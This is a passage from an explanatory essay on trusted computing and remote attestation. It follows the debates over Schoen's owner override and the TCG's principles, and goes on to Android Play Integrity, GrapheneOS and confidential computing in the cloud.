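Schoen wrote in December 2003 that no vendor had shown much interest in the override. By October 2004, TCG member companies had objected that owners sometimes need to bind themselves. For example, a manufacturer may send confidential designs to a supplier on condition that its staff open them only in a program that prevents copying. The supplier owns its PCs, so it could use the override to break the agreement without being caught, and the manufacturer might therefore not send the designs at all. Schoen considered the market for such arrangements mostly speculative, but he took the objection seriously enough to look for ways to allow them. His comments to the TCG set out four approaches, including the override and variations on it.

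The simplest proposal was to remove attestation and keep sealed storage. The owner would start her PC from a disc she trusted, create a secret key and seal it. She could later test the machine by sending it a random challenge. It could answer only if it could unseal the key, which it could do only if its software had not changed. A bank could use the same test if she told it which key to expect, but it would have to take her word for which software the key was sealed to.

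Removing attestation deals with Bechtold's sealed secret about as well as the override does. A messaging company could still seal a secret to its program, but it would have no reliable way to check which program had received it. Files that a word processor has already sealed would stay locked, because locking them doesn't involve attestation, so sealed storage alone still fails Bechtold's test for files. Kursawe and Stüble also proposed a remedy for this, which was to let owners choose a setup in which they know the storage root key that protects everything the chip seals. Their version would record this choice in the startup measurements, so a film seller could use attestation to refuse such machines. If the TCG removed attestation as well, the seller could not detect this choice, and sealed storage would pass Bechtold's test because owners could open their files in any program that understood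 the format.

Another approach, which Nikita Borisov had suggested, was to give the owner the private key that signs attestations, or let her generate it and load a copy into the chip. The owner could then sign any report she liked, with the same effect as the override but fewer changes to the chip. But she would have to protect the key. If she left it on her hard disk, a virus could copy it and sign false reports without anyone pressing a button.

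Schoen answered the companies by proposing that independent third parties, rather than chip makers, certify the chips. Each certificate would work only between organisations that had registered with one another. The supplier could let the manufacturer verify its PCs without letting a software company or film seller do the same. He had not worked out a mechanism, and said that some TCG members would probably find the extra effort absurd. He wanted that effort because it would discourage companies from demanding attestation from the general public. It might not discourage a dominant company, which could make registration a condition of becoming a customer.

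The most unusual idea was to make attestations slow to verify. The chip would add a secret random number to the register values before signing them, and the verifier would have to try possible numbers until one matched the signature. If each check took, for example, an hour of processor time, an employer could check 50 PCs in 50 processor-hours. A film service that checked a million customers every day would need about 42,000 processors running continuously.

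A large company could divide each search among many processors and get its answer quickly. Schoen therefore suggested using a time-lock puzzle, a calculation whose steps must be done in order, so extra processors do not speed it up. A company willing to pay for more processors could still check many customers at once. It might also need to check each customer only once. After one slow attestation, it could send the customer's program a secret to seal, and from then on ask only for proof that the program had the secret. Bechtold's sealed secret would give verifiers another reliable sign of which software was running. Schoen recognised the general problem, writing that the scheme would probably fail if verifiers could find such a sign.

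In 2023, Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would let websites request attestations from browsers. As another way to discourage coerced attestation, Google considered having Chrome withhold attestations from a small percentage of computers, so that any site insisting on them would lose some ordinary customers. EFF replied in *WEI?* that many sites would accept the loss, and that Google's advertising business gave it a reason to keep the percentage low. EFF accepted attestation for purposes such as checking voting machines, but held that owners should be able to give a website whatever answer it requires, true or not. Cory Doctorow writes in Pluralistic's *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible* (2026) that Google abandoned the proposal after public protest, and he makes the same objection to a newer Google check on Android phones.

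## The Trusted Computing Group's principles and how attestation came to be used

The companies' standard reply to their critics was that the TPM leaves its owner in charge. The TCG's *Trusted Platform Module FAQ*, as it stood in October 2006, addresses whether the chip can control what software runs: "No. There is no ability to do this." Safford had given the same answer in 2002. The FAQ also says that software needs no certificate to run on a machine with a TPM, and that anyone can issue certificates.

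The FAQ does not mention DRM, but Intel's 2003 flyer for business customers, *Protecting Your Vital Business Data with the Trusted Platform Module*, does. It called the chip "opt-in" and under the owner's control at all times, and said that the design had "no provision to enforce DRM". According to Schoen, the TCG itself was more careful, saying that its architecture was not a DRM system but that DRM was one possible application.

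The TCG's version held up better. In February 2006 Lenovo demonstrated a laptop that used the chip to restrict PDF files. In *Yes, Trusted Computing Is Used For DRM*, Dornan (2006) describes swiping a finger across a sensor to open one and being refused. The file's author decided who could read it, regardless of who owned the laptop, and the chip could report every attempt. Intel's statement was still literally true, because Lenovo's software applied the rule and the chip only supported it.

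### Six principles and a rule against coercion

The TCG's main written answer was *Design, Implementation, and Usage Principles for TPM-Based Platforms*, which has six principles. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in his August 2005 essay *Trusted Computing Best Practices* that version 1.0 came out that June with a May date on its cover.

| Principle | What the TCG asked for |
|---|---|
| Security | Components protect important data and report the machine's state reliably, and the owner fully controls the reporting |
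| Privacy | Products follow privacy laws and guidelines, including the EU's data protection directive |
| Interoperability | Products create no new obstacles to working together, except "for the purpose of security" |
| Portability of data | Products respect established practices of data ownership |
| Controllability | Owners opt in, and users can switch the functions off unless this breaks the owner's policy |
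| Ease of use | People without technical knowledge can understand and use the functions |

The document also says that coercing people into using the TPM is "not an appropriate use of the TCG technology". It says service providers should not require the technology unless their service needs that level of security.

The Principles were not binding. The TCG described them as guidance and admitted that it could do little to stop a manufacturer determined to ignore them, other than say that the manufacturer's product broke them. It hoped that public review, or perhaps independent auditors, would show which companies complied.

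### Whose security?

Schoen had commented on a draft in October 2004. The draft condemned coercion but allowed it where it was "completely appropriate", for instance where an industry considered it necessary to stay in business. Schoen objected that most firms describe their controversial decisions this way. The exception could also spread coercion, because a company that expected its rivals to demand attestation might decide it had to do the same.

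The draft let an application refuse to work with other software only for "clearly-articulated security goals". Schoen asked who had to be told about these goals. The final version requires them to be "clearly-disclosed and publicly-available", which answers his question but leaves open what counts as a security goal. Schoen gave the example of the iPod. When RealNetworks made its music files play on iPods, Apple accused it of behaving like a hacker. Apple could describe blocking RealNetworks as a security goal, although many iPod owners would have been happy to allow it.

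Pursuing a goal that everyone shares can still exclude outsiders. Netrek, an online game with public source code, accepts only approved copies of its program because players could cheat with altered ones. Its developers want other people to write compatible versions, but someone they trust has to examine each new version first, so outsiders cannot play with their own versions just because the code is public.

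Schoen's other complaint was about the word "control". Under the draft, an owner controlled attestation if she could switch it off or refuse a particular request. He compared this to a car that its owner may drive anywhere but may not modify. The draft also promised to enforce "the owner's security policy". If that included the rules of every program she chose to run, he wrote, spyware would be carrying out her policy too. He wanted the TCG to give the owner's wishes priority over any application or service.

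Stefan Bechtold was more sympathetic to the TCG. In a January 2005 post for Stanford CIS, he called Schoen's argument about the cost of interoperability "pretty powerful" and said he had found no good response to it. But he thought EFF should have acknowledged that every proposed remedy for attestation had drawbacks, and that somebody needed to compare them.

When the final document appeared, Bechtold wrote a longer review for Stanford CIS and said the TCG should be "applauded" for it. He liked its frankness about conflicts that nobody can fully resolve, such as the one between detailed control for owners and ease of use. His main doubt was about its reliance on market forces. The TCG expected customers who received clear notice to choose the products that treated them best. This works only if there are competing products, and the document barely addresses markets where there are none.

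Competition law might have helped in such markets, but it had gaps. In *Should Consumers Trust Trusted Computing?*, a report for a Canadian consumer group, Hariton and Palihapitiya (2006) noted that Canada's law counted incompatible product specifications among possible anti-competitive acts but exempted companies that were only exercising their copyrights or patents.

### Microsoft's delay and the missing licence

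Schneier thought the Principles were "basically a good document", though he complained that a company could call almost anything security, including protection from competitors. He hoped governments would buy only computers that complied, which would have given the voluntary document some force.

Schneier also reported that Microsoft, which had a seat on the TCG's board, had delayed publication by demanding more review and had then blocked the Principles from covering Trusted Network Connect, a specification for checking computers before they join a company's network. The official reason was that the authors had not written the Principles with software-only systems in mind. Schneier called this absurd, since about a dozen wording changes would have fixed it. He suspected that Microsoft wanted to keep Windows Vista outside the rules, but he had no direct evidence of this. One of his readers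 pointed out that Microsoft could simply have ignored a voluntary document.

The TCG published an updated version of its principles in December 2005 (Bechtold, *New Best Practices Version*, 2006). The TCG says the current version applies to all its specifications, for software as well as hardware. This removed the exception Schneier had objected to, but compliance remained voluntary.

At a conference in Berlin in January 2005, Anderson argued that the TCG should have made its rules enforceable by holding the patents needed to build the technology and licensing them only for acceptable uses. The TCG owned no such patents. Bechtold doubted that its members would have agreed to pool theirs, and wasn't sure that licences could produce an open and competitive system anyway. In 2004, Schoen had made a point similar to Anderson's when he found it "remarkable" that companies so experienced in licensing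 had found no way to enforce the Principles. Licences can enforce restrictions on customers, as those for Ultra HD Blu-ray players did.

### Anonymous attestation

The TCG also offered a technical answer to privacy concerns by introducing Direct Anonymous Attestation in version 1.2 of the chip's specification. European data protection authorities had met TCG representatives several times in 2003 through their joint advisory body, the Article 29 Working Party. Its *Working Document on Trusted Computing Platforms* (2004) credits the TCG with adopting several of the authorities' suggestions in that version.

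With this method, an issuer first checks that a chip is genuine and gives it a credential. When a bank later asks for a report, the chip proves that it has a valid credential without revealing which one. If the owner agrees, the chip can use a pseudonym so that the bank recognises the machine when it connects again.

The Working Party considered this an improvement but pointed out that application developers could still choose the older method, which relies on a trusted third party. It added that reports could not be called anonymous if a company could link them to a person or build a profile. A bank, for example, knows who its customer is as soon as she logs in.

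Schoen considered anonymous attestation only "second-best", because coerced attestation does harm even when it reveals nothing about a person's identity. For example, a film seller can reject a customer's choice of player without knowing her name. Schoen preferred that companies not demand attestations from the public.

The Article 29 Working Party also questioned how free people would be to choose whether to use a TPM. Employees had no say, because their employers owned the machines. People at home could still buy a PC without the chip, but because so much of the industry supported it, the TPM might become "a necessary feature to participate in the information society". The Working Party wanted security to match the risk, with stronger security for opening a medical file online than for registering at a news site.

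### The chip comes switched on

Around 2011 the US National Security Agency (NSA) argued in *The Case for Turning on Trusted Platform Modules*, a paper on the TCG's website, that the TCG's opt-in rule had held back security. Over 400 million TPMs had shipped in eight years, but several major manufacturers delivered them switched off, and others left them in states that varied by model. Software developers could not rely on finding a working chip, so few of them used it.

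The NSA wanted manufacturers to deliver TPMs ready for use, without someone having to enable them at the keyboard first. The TCG had just approved an interface that made this possible. Administrators and end users would still have options for controlling their private information. But the NSA was asking for much the same thing the Working Party had feared, a chip so widespread that software could assume it was present. Whether that harms owners depends on how the software uses the chip. For example, disk encryption protects them, but a bank's demand for attestation may not.

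### Attestation on Android phones

Much of what the critics discussed in 2003 now runs on hardware other than the TPM.

| Use | Hardware | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| BitLocker disk encryption | TPM | The owner, against thieves and altered startup software |
| Lenovo's restricted documents (2006) | TPM | The author, against readers |
| High-quality film streaming on PCs | Graphics processor | The film seller, against customers who copy |
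| Google's Play Integrity | The phone's own protected key store | The app's maker, against altered apps and devices |
| Confidential computing in the cloud | Mainly the server's processor | The customer, against the cloud company |

Google gave up Web Environment Integrity, its 2023 plan for attestation on websites, but apps on Android phones can use a similar system called Play Integrity. An app requests a verdict on itself and the phone from Google's servers, and the app's developer decides how to act on it. Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* explains that one part of the verdict shows whether the app is the unmodified version that Google's store recognises, and another shows whether the phone is a genuine device that Google has certified.

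The evidence comes from a key that Google places in the phone's protected hardware. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* says that every verdict on these phones now requires hardware-backed evidence. A software vendor's article, *Google Play Integrity API behavioral changes*, says all apps were switched automatically in May 2025. This evidence is meant to prevent false answers like those that got customers past the banks' browser checks in 2003.

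Services have real security reasons for using these checks. Criminals distribute altered copies of banking apps and run apps in large numbers on simulated phones. The strictest verdict also requires a recent security update, and an optional one indicates whether other apps could capture the screen. A bank might reasonably want this information before it allows a payment.

The checks also favour Google's own shop and the systems it approves. Google's October 2025 post *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration* describes an automatic protection that developers can turn on, which prompts anyone who gets the app through another channel to get it from Google Play instead. This may protect users from a tampered copy, but it also steers them away from rival shops.

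GrapheneOS, an independent version of Android focused on privacy and security, is the clearest example of the problem. Google has not certified it, so it fails the device check even when nobody has tampered with the phone. Its developers say that the great majority of Android apps work, but that roughly a tenth of banking apps do not run. In posts collected as *it might actually be over*, they wrote that many Uber and Lyft drivers suddenly had to stop using GrapheneOS when those companies banned it. Uber seems to have lifted its ban later.

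The phone's hardware does not require any of this. GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* explains that an app can use Android's standard hardware attestation directly and add GrapheneOS's signing keys to its list of accepted systems, which lets it check that the phone is running an unaltered copy of GrapheneOS. The developers call this a much stronger check than Play Integrity, and several banks have agreed to accept their system.

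Even so, each bank has to decide and maintain its list for a small number of customers. Schoen predicted something very similar in 2004 about Samba and Windows servers. GrapheneOS has done the technical work to run Android apps, but it cannot pass the check without help from companies that have little to gain.

European companies have proposed Unified Attestation as an alternative to Google's system. In March 2026 GrapheneOS asked app developers to boycott it, as PiunikaWeb's *GrapheneOS calls on privacy focused app developers to boycott European Unified Attestation* (2026) reported. GrapheneOS argued that the scheme would replace Google's control with a list managed by phone vendors, and that companies selling phones should not decide which operating systems may run apps. GrapheneOS's developers say they have also complained to the European Commission about Play Integrity several times,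 so far without result.

PiunikaWeb adds that the checks have locked some owners of phones with alternative systems out of the social network X as well as their banks. A social network does not seem to need the same protection as a bank account, and the Working Party had warned about this kind of mismatch.

These cases also test a claim in the TCG's 2004 draft that a bank which did not insist on attestation "might not stay solvent for long". Schoen replied that banks were managing without it, and that even the recent rise in phishing had not led to any widely publicised bank failures. More than twenty years later, banks still serve customers through ordinary web browsers, and most banking apps accept GrapheneOS, so the draft was wrong to suggest that banks needed attestation to survive. But Schoen had also expected banks to persuade customers to use TPM security without coercion, and some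 banks now require customers' phones to pass a check.

### When the customer does not own the machine

Cloud computing is a harder case for the critics. A hospital that rents a server to process patient records may want protection from the cloud company that owns the server, or from its staff. In what the industry calls confidential computing, the processor blocks the cloud company's own operating system from accessing the hospital's part of the memory, much as memory curtaining would have done on a PC. The processor also signs a report of the software it has loaded there, which the hospital can check before sending any records.

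The same arrangement can protect people who use AI models on rented machines. A March 2025 white paper from the Trusted Computing Group, *Trusted Computing Future*, describes a confidential computing architecture for AI inference (running a trained model to answer requests) and focuses on data residency, the requirement that data stay within a particular country or region.

The hospital's protection depends on the server's owner being unable to produce a false report. With Schoen's override, the cloud company could run software that copied the records while the server attested to the version the hospital had approved. Schoen argued that the owner should have the final say because the owner is being asked to buy the computer. This makes sense for a PC at home, but in the cloud the hospital is paying too. His proposal for certificates that work only between registered organisations would suit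 this case better, since the cloud company could register with its customers.

The TCG's Principles do not settle the matter either, because they give owners more control than users. In 2005, Bechtold noticed a similar difficulty with mobile phones. Network operators liked to think of phones as part of their networks, which would make the operator the owner and the customer only a user. The customer could then switch off the chip's functions only if the operator's policy allowed it. The TCG suggested dividing the functions between the owners, but Bechtold pointed out that it did not say who would decide which functions each owner controlled.

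Bargaining power matters here as well as ownership. A cloud company lets customers check its servers because this helps sell its services. Someone who uses GrapheneOS gains nothing from her bank's check, and if the bank rejects her phone, she has to change her operating system, find another bank or bank in a browser.
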